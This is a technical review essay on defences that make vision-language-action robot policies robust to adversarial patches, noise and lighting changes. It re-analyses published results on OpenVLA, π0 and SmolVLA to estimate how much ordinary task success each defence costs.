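### Retraining only the encoder

Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed as a reference, and $E$ a copy of it that training changes. For a camera image $v$ and the same image with a patch pasted in, $v\oplus\delta$, the training objective is

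$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb E_{v}\Big[\tfrac12\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac12\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original output, and the second moves its output on patched images toward that same target. Each training update first makes the patch a little more damaging and then adjusts the encoder. The patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 updates so that the encoder can't just learn to resist one pattern.

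The language model can stay unchanged because it receives only the encoder's vectors, not the image itself. If both terms reached zero, a patched image would produce the same vectors as the clean one, and the policy would choose the same action as before the encoder was hardened. Ordinary task success would not fall either.

In practice the terms can't both reach zero, because a patch hides part of the scene. Suppose it covers a spot where half the training images show a bowl and half show bare table, and the images are otherwise the same. The patched images are then identical, and the output with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the outputs for the bowl and the bare table. The encoder uses the same weights for clean images, so learning to produce this average may also make its clean output less precise. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they placed patches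 without knowing where the objects were.

The objective also compares vectors rather than actions. A small change in the vectors could shift the gripper by a centimetre if it affects a feature the language model uses to determine position, while a larger change elsewhere might have no effect. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot still completes its tasks.

### An average that hides opposite changes

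Xu and colleagues report failure rates, so a higher failure rate on clean inputs means a loss of ordinary task success. Before hardening, their own patches caused 100% failure on all four suites.

| Suite | Clean failure before (%) | Clean failure after (%) | Change (points) | Failure with patch after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 | 17.9 | +3.8 | 39.4 |
| Object | 12.0 | 17.3 | +5.3 | 58.6 |
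| Goal | 26.9 | 22.8 | −4.1 | 73.9 |
| Long | 48.1 | 49.0 | +0.9 | 91.2 |
| Average | 25.3 | 26.8 | +1.5 | 65.8 |

The paper reports an average rise of 1.6 points in the failure rate and calls it minor. But the gain on Goal offsets nearly half of the combined losses on Spatial and Object. Without Goal, the average rise would be 3.3 points. On Object, failures rose by 44%, which someone using the robot for that kind of task would notice.

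Each clean rate comes from 1,500 episodes, 500 under each of three seeds. If all the episodes were independent, the change would be 4.1 standard errors from zero on Object, 2.8 on Spatial, 2.6 on Goal and 0.5 on Long. The first three exceed the usual threshold for significance, but the average of the four changes, at 1.9 standard errors, falls just short. If the seeds mostly repeated the same 500 starting scenes with the same outcomes, the effective sample would be closer to 500 episodes, and only the loss on Object would still exceed the threshold.

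OpenVLA has a separate fine-tuned model for each suite, so the table covers four hardened encoders. The paper doesn't report training any of them more than once, so the changes of −4.1 to +5.3 points could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

### Why Goal improved

The usual control, an equal amount of fine-tuning without patches, would do nothing with this objective. The encoder starts as an exact copy of $E_0$, so without patches the error is zero from the beginning. The objective also contains no demonstrated actions, so the policy's improvement on Goal can't come from more practice at the task.

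A better control would paste in squares of random noise instead of patches optimised to cause damage. If Goal improved just as much, the benefit would come from covering parts of the image, which is a common way to make vision models less dependent on single details. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations would instead test whether the Goal model had been undertrained to begin with.

The gain on Goal may also depend on an unusually poor baseline. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean failure rate of 20.8% for the original OpenVLA on Goal, about 6 points lower than Xu and colleagues measured. For the hardened model, it lists the same four clean rates and the same averages under the patches as Xu and colleagues, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied these figures instead of repeating the experiment. Against their baselines, the hardened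 model loses 2 points on Goal instead of gaining 4, and its average loss rises from 1.5 points to about 3.5. This calculation mixes two tests and is no more trustworthy than the original one, but it leaves unclear whether hardening improves or reduces clean performance on Goal.

### How much protection the loss buys

On Spatial, the hardened encoder lowers success by 3.8 points without the patch and raises it by 60.6 points with the patch. It would therefore complete more tasks overall than the original if patches appeared in more than about 6% of episodes. That threshold is 11% on Object and 9% on Long. On Long, however, the policy still fails 91.2% of patched episodes, so hardening does little to make it usable there.

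Hardening the encoder reduced the average failure rate with random noise patches in view from 46.7% to 27.2%, almost the same as the hardened model's 26.8% failure rate without patches. Hardening could therefore benefit a robot that is likely to encounter meaningless stickers, even if nobody attacks it.

Protection against deliberate attacks depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they rebuilt their patches against the hardened encoder. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* tested rebuilt patches on OpenVLA-OFT with the same defence. The hardened model completed 96.2% of Goal episodes and 85.2% of Long episodes against patches built for the original policy, but only 85.4% and 43.8% against patches rebuilt for the hardened model. The undefended policy completed 10.0% of Long episodes under attack, so rebuilding the patches removed more than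 half of the apparent gain.

A different kind of patch, designed by Zhang and colleagues, defeats the defence almost completely. It draws the model's attention away from the objects and onto itself. The hardened OpenVLA failed 96.6% of episodes on average under this attack.

### Models with two cameras

Xu and colleagues tested their defence only on OpenVLA, which uses one camera. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* applied it to OpenVLA-OFT and π0, two VLA models that have an additional camera on the wrist. The results under attack are for patches built against the original policies.

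| Model and suite | Nominal success before (%) | Nominal success after (%) | Nominal loss (points) | Success with patches, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 22.2 / 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 | 92.6 | 0.6 | 10.0 / 85.2 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 49.6 / 89.4 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 | 78.6 | 2.4 | 32.8 / 72.6 |

Each success rate comes from 500 episodes, which is too few to distinguish any one of these losses from zero. The average loss is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 3.1 if the episodes are independent. All four comparisons show a loss, so a small loss is more likely than none. For comparison, *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains the whole π0 model, reports a drop from 96.0% to 95.5%.

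The loss is larger when the encoder was hardened on other tasks. The same paper took the change in the encoder's weights from hardening on Spatial and added it to models for Goal and Long, without further training. Nominal success fell by 4.2 points on Goal and 3.0 on Long for OpenVLA-OFT, by 8.8 and 7.6 for OpenVLA, and by 6.2 and 10.0 for π0. A likely reason is that the clean-image term keeps the encoder's output from drifting only on images like those it was trained on, and not on scenes from another suite.

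The size of the weight change also affects nominal success. The paper averaged the weight changes from Spatial and Object and added the result to OpenVLA-OFT at several strengths. At 1.35 times the average, nominal success was 97.2% on Goal, the same as before hardening, and 92.4% on Long. At twice the average, nominal success fell to 86.4% on Goal and 76.8% on Long. The larger change did not improve robustness either, as success under patches fell from 95.4% to 74.2% on Goal and from 79.4% to 54.4% on Long.

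### Encoder training with a smaller reported loss

Zhang and colleagues developed a defence, SARF, that also retrains only the encoder. One loss term keeps the encoder's vectors close to the original's. Another keeps the model's attention on the same parts of the image as the original model's when it chooses an action, and a third preserves the relations between features of task-relevant objects. OpenVLA's average failure rate without a patch rose only from 23.2% to 23.5%. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their own attention-grabbing patch against the hardened model, the failure rate was 28.6%.

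Their experiments on Spatial, in which they removed one term at a time, are more informative about nominal loss than the small average change.

| Training on Spatial | Clean failure (%) | Failure with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 14.2 | 100 |
| All three terms | 14.4 | 17.0 |
| Without the anchor | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Without the attention term | 14.2 | 87.5 |

Hardening the encoder without the anchor lowers nominal success by 17 points. Adding the anchor removes almost all of that loss and also makes the policy more resistant to the patch. At least in this experiment, then, most of the loss came from letting the encoder drift and wasn't necessary for robustness. The attention term provides most of the protection.

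Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, added a further term that controls how the model's attention moves from one time step to the next. They report an even smaller increase in average clean failure, from 23.2% to 23.3%. This result should be treated with caution because clean failure rose by exactly 0.1 points on each of the four suites, although every rate comes from three runs of 500 episodes. Even if the two policies were equally good, independent sampling would produce four differences this small only about once in 20,000 tries. Testing both policies from the same starting scenes would make close agreement more likely, but policies with different encoders should still fail on somewhat different scenes.

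The comparison table in *VLAGuard* also seems to contain copying errors. On Long, it lists a failure rate of 54.0% for the defence of Xu and colleagues under their own patch, but the figure in the original paper is 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues report 54.0% for SARF on the same test.

All three follow-up studies come from one group in Shenzhen and have overlapping authors. Their finding that a hardened encoder can keep nearly all of its nominal success is plausible, especially given the effect of the anchor, but no independent group has replicated it yet.

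Another option is to leave the policy's weights unchanged and add a detector that intervenes when it finds a patch. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested one on 100 episodes per suite. OpenVLA's clean success averaged 68.0% both with and without the detector, and π0's fell from 92.0% to 91.8%. Under one type of patch, the detector raised OpenVLA's success on Spatial from 0% to 64%. With so few episodes, the test could have missed a loss of up to about 6 points in OpenVLA's clean success. But a detector can only reduce clean success through false alarms, which are easier to count and adjust than a change spread across an encoder's weights.

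### No clean trials of hardened physical robots

The Shenzhen group also tested its defences on a PiPER robot arm, with 100 trials per task and condition. *VLAGuard* alone covers 2,000 trials. In all three studies, however, the trials without a patch used only the original policy, so none measured nominal loss on the physical robot.

The SARF trials still allow a rough estimate of the hardened policy's nominal loss. Over three tasks, the original policy succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch, and the hardened policy succeeded in 65.0% with one. If removing the patch doesn't make the hardened policy worse, its nominal loss is at most about 7 points, or up to about 14 once sampling error is included. For the defence of Xu and colleagues, the corresponding figures in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* are 68.0% and 48.5% over four tasks, so the loss could be nearly 20 points before sampling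 error is included. Running the hardened policies for another 100 trials per task without the patch would have measured the loss directly.

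## The π0 model trained against noise in images, instructions and actions

Hardening a visual encoder protects a VLA model only against changes in what its cameras see. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues trained a whole policy, π0, to withstand faulty motor commands and oddly worded instructions as well. On LIBERO, average success under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while nominal success fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. They conclude that the robustness does not come at the expense of clean performance. (An unrelated method from November 2025, also called *RobustVLA*, uses reinforcement learning.)

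### How π0 turns random numbers into actions

π0 joins a pretrained vision-language model to a smaller network of about 300 million parameters, the action expert. It outputs a short sequence of future actions at once, and it produces them by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and moves them step by step towards a suitable action. For training, let $A^0$ be the random numbers, $A^1$ the demonstrated actions and τ a position on the straight line between them:

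$$A^\tau=(1-\tau)A^0+\tau A^1,\qquad u=A^1-A^0$$

The network receives the observation $o$ and the point $A^\tau$, and learns to output $u$, the movement from start to finish. (The paper's $u$ has the opposite sign, which makes no difference.) If one command starts at −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.2, then $u$ is 0.6 and the halfway point is −0.1.

At test time the policy has no demonstrated action, so it starts from new random numbers and follows its own predictions in a few small steps. Different random numbers can lead to different actions, so a flow-matching policy can pass an obstacle on either side instead of averaging the two routes.

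### The worst small change to a demonstrated action

Guo and colleagues found that existing models were most vulnerable to noise in motor commands. Noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of the commands' range, cut π0's success to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 cut it to zero. Their first new training term adds a disturbance δ of at most 0.03 to each demonstrated command. PGD searches for the δ that raises the flow-matching loss most, in three steps of 0.01. Adding δ moves the point on the line by τδ and changes the correct output from $u$ to $u+\delta$.

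An image attack leaves the target action alone, but this one changes it. Suppose the network's error in one command is $e$. Leaving aside the small shift in $A^\tau$, the worst δ has whichever sign adds to the error, so with a budget of ε the squared error becomes

$$(|e|+\varepsilon)^2=e^2+2\varepsilon|e|+\varepsilon^2$$

With ε = 0.03, the middle term is six times as large as $e^2$ when the error is 0.01, but only a fifth as large when the error is 0.3. By this calculation, the method matters most for small errors and so mainly rewards precision, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a penalty on outliers. This emphasis on precision would explain why the method need not make the undisturbed robot worse.

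The weakness of this term is that it never shows the policy what happens after a wrong movement. The recorded images stay the same whatever δ is, whereas a simulator would show the arm in the wrong place and let the policy practise correcting it. This may be why average success under the five kinds of action noise rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%.

### Disturbed inputs and the bandit rule

The second new term keeps the demonstrated action but disturbs the camera image or the instruction, for example by rotating the image, adding noise to it or rewording the command. PGD then changes each pixel by up to 8 further levels, in three steps of 2 levels from a random start. This search is much shorter than the ten-step attack Trinh and colleagues used on VLA models.

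Each update uses one type of disturbance, and a bandit rule chooses it. Bandit rules are methods for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. This one picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest

$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much disturbance $i$ has raised the loss, $n$ counts all updates so far, and $n_i$ counts those that used disturbance $i$. With α = 1, the setting in the experiments, a disturbance used in 25 of the first 100 updates gets a bonus of 0.43, and one used in 5 gets 0.96. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful disturbances but returns to neglected ones. (The printed pseudocode rewards the rule with the negative of the disturbed loss, which would favour the mildest disturbance. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper describes the opposite.)

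### The combined loss

The full objective keeps the ordinary flow-matching loss and adds the two new terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L=\;&\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-u\|^2\\&+\lambda_{\text{in}}\max_{i,\,\eta}\|v_\theta(A^\tau,\omega_i(o)+\eta)-u\|^2\\&+\lambda_{\text{out}}\max_{\delta}\|v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\delta,o)-(u+\delta)\|^2\end{aligned}$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, $\omega_i$ is the chosen disturbance, and η is the extra pixel change. Both loss weights are 1, so the clean term counts as much as each of the others. Training ran for 30,000 updates of 32 examples each. It changed all of the action expert's weights but adjusted the vision-language model only through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

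Both new terms in what Guo and colleagues call a TRADES objective compare the network's output with a demonstrated action. TRADES itself compares the network's output on a disturbed input with its output on the undisturbed input. Guo and colleagues' method is closer to including some undisturbed examples in each training batch, which also recovered some of the clean accuracy that CIFAR-10 networks had lost.

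### Where the half-point loss might arise

The ablations remove parts of the method one at a time. "Random disturbances" means that training picked input disturbances at random instead of searching for the worst ones. The action, image and instruction columns show averages of the paper's individual results.

| Training | Undisturbed (%) | Action noise (%) | Disturbed images (%) | Disturbed instructions (%) | All 17 (%) |
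|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard π0 | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| Random disturbances | 94.8 | 44.3 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Action noise only | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Input noise only | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| Both, no bandit rule | 94.9 | 53.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 76.6 |

Training with action noise alone left nominal success unchanged, but every policy trained on disturbed inputs scored lower than standard π0. Any real loss therefore probably comes from training on disturbed inputs. A policy trained to give the same action for a clean image and a badly corrupted one may learn to ignore fine detail that it sometimes needs to grasp an object.

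The evidence for any loss is weak, though. The paper doesn't give the number of episodes, but the usual LIBERO protocol has 2,000 per policy. If the paper followed it, the difference between standard π0 (96.0%) and the full method (95.5%) is about 0.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.8. Detecting a true fall of that size would take about 25,500 episodes per policy. The three variants at 94.8% and 94.9% are each less than two standard errors below standard π0. Pooled, they are 2.2 standard errors below it, which suggests a loss, but the full method also trains on disturbed inputs and scored higher than they did.

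Other results in the appendix suggest that the outcome of training varies by more than half a percentage point. Changing only the settings of the bandit rule gave nominal success rates of 93.8%, 95.5% and 96.2%, the last of which is higher than standard π0's. With 2,000 episodes per policy, chance in the evaluation alone would rarely produce such a wide range. Either these settings matter more than Guo and colleagues believe, or results differ from one training run to the next. The paper doesn't report repeated runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

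The appendix also reports nominal success for three action-noise budgets: 95.8% at 0.015, 95.5% at 0.03 and 93.9% at 0.06. These policies also trained on disturbed inputs, so the effect of action noise should be measured against the policy trained with input noise only (94.9%), not standard π0 (96.0%). Compared with that baseline, nominal success is 0.9 points higher at the smallest budget, 0.6 points higher at the middle one and 1.0 point lower at the largest, so only the largest budget looks harmful.

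The baseline is also in doubt because standard π0 appears to be the publicly released model rather than a matched control given the same 30,000 LoRA updates without disturbances. The clean results are averages over the four LIBERO suites, so a loss on one suite could cancel a gain on another, as happened with the hardened OpenVLA encoder.

### OpenVLA results without a clean baseline

Guo and colleagues adapted the method to OpenVLA, which chooses each command from a fixed list of intervals. The adversary may move a demonstrated command within its interval or into a neighbouring one. Average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 34.4% to 47.6%, but the results table doesn't include success without disturbances, so readers can't use it to calculate any nominal loss.

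Results under the mildest disturbances give a rough indication of ordinary task success. Under motion blur, the hardened model succeeded 80.9% of the time, up from 59.3% for the original. Xu and colleagues measured about 75% for the original OpenVLA with no disturbance, so a severe loss of ordinary success seems unlikely. Under changes in lighting, however, the hardened model's success rate was 64.9%, barely above the original's 64.4%.

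### A physical arm that always succeeded

The physical tests used a Fairino FR5 arm and four tasks, such as picking up a bowl and putting bread on a plate. With 25 demonstrations per task, every method completed all undisturbed trials. Guo and colleagues then disturbed the lighting and surroundings, the motors, the spoken instructions and the camera images, running ten trials per task for each type of disturbance. Under these disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate over the four tasks was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

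They repeated the first task, picking up a blue bowl from a blue plate, with more demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | π0, disturbed (%) | RobustVLA, disturbed (%) | Either method, undisturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 100 |

Each disturbed rate corresponds to 40 trials, so the hardened policy with 25 demonstrations completed 37 trials and π0 with 100 demonstrations completed 26. That difference is too large to be chance. On this task, robust training raised success under disturbance more than using four times as many demonstrations did. The paper's claim that π0 has stopped improving is less clear, because 60% and 65% differ by only two trials.

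The results without disturbances can't show whether robust training reduced ordinary task success. If each policy had ten undisturbed trials per task, a perfect score on one task would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and perfect scores on all four tasks would be consistent with an overall failure rate of up to 7%.

More trials would help only to a limited extent, because a task can be too easy to reveal a loss. Suppose a placement succeeds if it lands within 2 cm of the target along one direction. A standard policy whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm succeeds in 99.99% of trials, and a robust policy with a standard deviation of 0.7 cm succeeds in 99.6%. Almost any experiment would score both at about 100%. If the task instead allows only 1 cm of error, they succeed in 95% and 85% of trials.

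LIBERO is also close to this ceiling. Its demonstrations show each task 50 times in almost the same layout, so a policy can succeed largely by repeating a learned movement. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) note in *RageVLA* that π0 scores zero on almost every test in a variant of LIBERO that moves the objects or changes the task. Robust training could weaken a policy's ability to locate objects without lowering its standard LIBERO score much. Robust training could also weaken the policy's use of colour, a problem that *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* links to training for changes in lighting.

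Measuring how the robot completes a task would reveal more than counting successes. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) found that some VLA models had similar success rates under the same disturbance but moved substantially differently in successful episodes. For the FR5 arm, the time taken, number of attempted grasps and distance from the intended position could all have shown a loss while success stayed at 100%.

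### Robustness against noise and against an attacker

The small drop in ordinary task success is impressive only if the policy became much more robust. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a low weight on robustness preserved most of the clean accuracy but gave much less protection than a higher weight did. RobustVLA could also have preserved task success by gaining less robustness, and its tests do not rule this out.

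Many of the test disturbances resemble those used in training. The largest gains were on disturbed images, where average success rose by 27 points. Under external force, which Guo and colleagues say the policy had not encountered in training, success rose by 3.7 points, from 37.1% to 40.8%. A company that knows which camera faults to expect can reasonably train on them, but these results provide less evidence about faults nobody anticipated.

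The tests also use random disturbances rather than ones optimised against the policy, although training used PGD. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, an optimised patch reduced standard π0's success to between 8% and 40%, depending on the suite. Testing the hardened policy against such a patch, or against PGD on its camera images, would show how much worst-case robustness accompanied its half-point loss in ordinary success.

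π0's own reputation for robustness may depend on weak tests. Guo and colleagues chose it because it withstood their disturbances better than OpenVLA did. *DRIFT* (2026) argues that much of the apparent robustness of flow-matching policies comes from attacks that ignore the steps by which they turn random numbers into actions.

Random action noise also imitates a worn robot poorly. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, point out that real errors depend on the arm's position and recent movements, and that each joint contributes differently. A joint with worn gears, for example, lags when it reverses direction. They built a simulated benchmark with such errors and tested a method that keeps adjusting the policy to the difference between commanded and actual movement. It did better than Guo and colleagues' method in all seven scenarios.

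### Other robust VLA models from 2026

Later work also reports small changes in nominal success, but with different methods. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy first on increasingly disturbed instructions and images, then on clean data alone. The disturbances are random, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the small network between the visual encoder and the language model so that it filters out noise, and uses no corrupted training images.

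| Method and model | Undisturbed before (%) | Undisturbed after (%) | Nominal loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA, π0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 0.5 |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | 70.25 | 69.25 | 1.0 |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 95.75 | 0.75 |
| STRONG-VLA, π0 | 89.75 | 92.5 | −2.75 |
| StableVLA, VLA-Adapter | 96.15 | 96.65 | −0.5 |

These losses are similar to the 0.6 to 2.4 points that *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* found after hardening only the encoder. None of the three STRONG-VLA changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Its success rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 episodes per condition. The 95% margins of error on the three changes would then be about 6, 3 and 4 points.

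The gain on π0 is relative to a baseline 6 points lower than the baseline in RobustVLA. The second stage of training, which was clean, might have produced the gain even without disturbances in the first stage.

Xie and colleagues argue that clean and disturbed examples pull the network in conflicting directions, so training on both at once lowers clean performance. Their measurements support a weaker claim, that the two directions start out nearly unrelated. They measured the cosine of the angle between the weight changes that each kind of example would produce, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and a negative value means conflict. For OpenVLA, the cosine between clean examples and examples with both text and image disturbed was 0.08, and joint training raised it to 0.45. Joint training also lowered the loss on clean examples from 0.257 to 0.155. The ablation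 table doesn't report success without disturbances, so it can't show whether joint training made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks.

The two-stage method lowered the clean loss much further, to 0.013, but OpenVLA's nominal success still fell by a point. Matching the demonstrations closely evidently did not help the policy complete more tasks.

Xie and colleagues tested a policy trained for robustness on a physical arm without a disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT put a cube on a plate in 8 of 10 trials before that training and in 6 of 10 afterwards. It put a carrot in a bowl in all 10 trials both times. A real drop of that size on the cube task would be serious, but a difference of two trials in ten could easily be due to chance.

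Fu and colleagues chose four physical tasks that were hard enough for a loss of success to show. In ten undisturbed trials of each task, the original model succeeded 23 times out of 40 and the modified one 24 times. With so few trials, the experiment could still have missed a loss of nearly 20 percentage points.

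## New objects, lighting and instructions after robust training

RobustVLA lost only half a point on LIBERO, but a policy can keep its score on familiar tasks and still lose an ability that those tasks never use. Finding such a loss takes tests that change something the benchmark holds fixed:

- **Unseen objects:** the policy has to handle an object that appeared nowhere in its training data.
- **Changed scenes:** the lighting, camera, background or positions differ, but the task is the same.
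- **Reworded instructions:** new words ask for the same action.
- **Swapped instructions:** the scene stays the same, but the words ask for a different action.

A policy can do well on reworded instructions by ignoring the words, and on many lighting tests by ignoring colour, but neither shortcut works when the instruction asks for a different object. In the clearest published case, robust training protected a policy against changes in lighting, but the policy could then only guess which of two objects to pick up.

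### A robot arm that confused red and blue

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka shone a coloured spotlight on a robot's workspace. They used an automated search of 300 trials to set the light's colour, brightness, height and beam width, aiming to push the arm as far off course as possible. They mainly tested SmolVLA, a VLA model whose vision-language part has about 500 million parameters.

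As a defence, they trained SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel, could shift by up to 180° in either direction, so any hue could become any other. They describe this as adversarial training, but they chose the changes at random instead of searching for the worst one.

| LIBERO suite | Standard, normal light (%) | Standard, spotlight (%) | Varied colours, normal light (%) | Varied colours, spotlight (%) |
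|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| Object | 89.4 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Long | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.2 |

On Spatial and Object, the policy seems to have become robust without losing nominal success. The 8-point nominal loss on Long is 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. The robustness may be overstated, because on Spatial and Object the policy did slightly better under the optimised spotlight than under random ones, which suggests that the spotlight was optimised only against the standard policy.

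Watanabe and colleagues then turned the camera images grey. The standard policy's success fell to between 0% and 10%, while the policy trained on varied colours scored about the same as before. They conclude that it had learned to discard colour. The test alone can't establish this, because the random saturation changes in training went down to zero. The policy had therefore trained on some nearly grey images, and could have learned to cope without colour while still using it when available.

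The physical experiment is much better evidence. A red ball and a blue ball were placed in front of a small SO-101 arm, and the instruction named the one to pick up. The policies learned from 240 demonstrations covering every placement of the two balls over four positions. Each policy had 80 trials in normal light, 40 for each colour. The paper gives success rates and the share of failures caused by grasping the wrong colour, so readers can calculate the counts.

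| Model and training | Correct ball | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, standard | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, varied colours | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, varied colours except hue | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5, standard | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5, varied colours | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, varied colours except hue | 41 | 39 | 0 |

After training on varied colours, SmolVLA chose between the balls no better than chance. Its nominal loss was 30 points, about four standard errors. But failures other than choosing the wrong ball fell from 15 to 4, so it had apparently become better at handling the balls. In a separate task with a single red ball, its success in normal light rose from 27 to 31 trials out of 40, so that task alone would not have revealed the loss.

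The π0.5 results can't show a loss of colour discrimination, because that model was already performing at chance after standard training. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its pretraining is the cause, though it could also be the fine-tuning. The evidence for a loss therefore comes from one model, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

SmolVLA's visual encoder stayed frozen during training and still passed on the same colour information, but the part of the model that chooses actions had learned not to use it. The paper's claim that this kind of training turns the visual encoder into a "grayscale processor" therefore can't be literally true of SmolVLA.

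### When the budget spans two colours

On the colour wheel, red is at 0° and orange at 30°. Suppose a robot sees one cup, equally likely to be red or orange, and hears "take the red cup". The robot should take a red cup and leave an orange one. One policy treats hues below 15° as red, and another ignores colour and always takes the cup.

| Correct decisions (%) | No shift | Random shift up to 30° | Worst shift up to 30° | Random shift up to 180° |
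|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by hue | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Ignores colour | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a budget of 30°, the adversary can make a red cup look exactly like an orange one. If the instruction is "take the red cup", the robot must still take the altered cup, because the correct action hasn't changed, but it must leave a real orange cup that produces the same image. No policy can do both, and "take the orange cup" leads to the same contradiction. The problem begins at a budget of 15°, half the distance between the colours, because the adversary can then make both cups look alike. Yang and colleagues' argument about the distance between image classes has the same limit.

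Training with random hue shifts of up to 30° still favours a policy that judges by hue, but worst-case training with the same limit favours one that ignores colour, even though that policy is wrong half the time when hues are not shifted. True adversarial training could therefore destroy colour discrimination with a much smaller limit than the random training of Watanabe and colleagues did. Their range of 180° was also extreme, since the default in the software they used is 18°, which could not turn red into blue.

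*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A network is too sensitive if a small change to the input alters its answer but not the correct one, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when a small change alters the correct one. Adversarial training reduces excessive sensitivity, but it also rewards excessive invariance once the perturbation budget is large enough to change the correct answer.

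Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits with a network that came with a guarantee. For 87% of test images, the network would keep giving the correct original label after any change of up to 40% of the pixel range. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The guarantee still held, but the original labels were no longer correct. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the examples altered by hand and 60% of those altered automatically.

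An adversary that can change each pixel by 8 levels is too weak to turn pure red into orange. That takes about 128 levels of added green, and adding 8 shifts the hue by only about 2°. The larger changes that stand in for lighting, camera position or moved objects carry a greater risk of teaching the robot to ignore differences that matter to its task. A better distance measure won't remove this risk in general, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Someone has to decide for each task which changes the robot may ignore.

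### Keeping the changes that matter

Watanabe and colleagues address the colour problem with ChromaGuard, which makes the same random changes but leaves hue alone. With this method, SmolVLA picked up the correct ball in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, compared with 78.8% and 21.3% after standard training. The other properties still had to vary widely. With narrower ranges for brightness and saturation, success under the spotlight was only 45.0%.

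In a harder task, the arm had to distinguish red from pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness. ChromaGuard varies both, but it still succeeded in 33 of 40 trials in normal light, compared with 26 for the standard policy and 20 for the one trained with varied hue. This is probably because both objects are in view, so the policy can compare them, and pink usually remains the paler of the two if a change affects the whole image.

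By the same reasoning, the red and blue balls could still be told apart when hue was varied. Turning all hues by 120° makes the red ball green and the blue ball red, so "pick up the red ball" is then paired with a movement towards the green one. The order of the two hues around the colour wheel still identifies the target, but SmolVLA evidently didn't learn to use it.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, make the distinction part of the training objective. Their method renders two altered versions of each camera image. One replaces the background and removes irrelevant objects, so the correct action stays the same. The other moves the target object, so the correct action usually changes. The loss is

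$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{same}})\big)-\beta\min\big\{c,\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{moved}})\big)\big\}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two action distributions differ, and $c$ caps the reward for making them differ. Peng and colleagues tested π0.5 on a simulated task of placing an object on a plate, under conditions that were not part of its training.

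| Success (%) | New table textures | New lighting | New target poses | More clutter, half of it new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| With the "ignore" term | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 |
| With the "react" term | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 |

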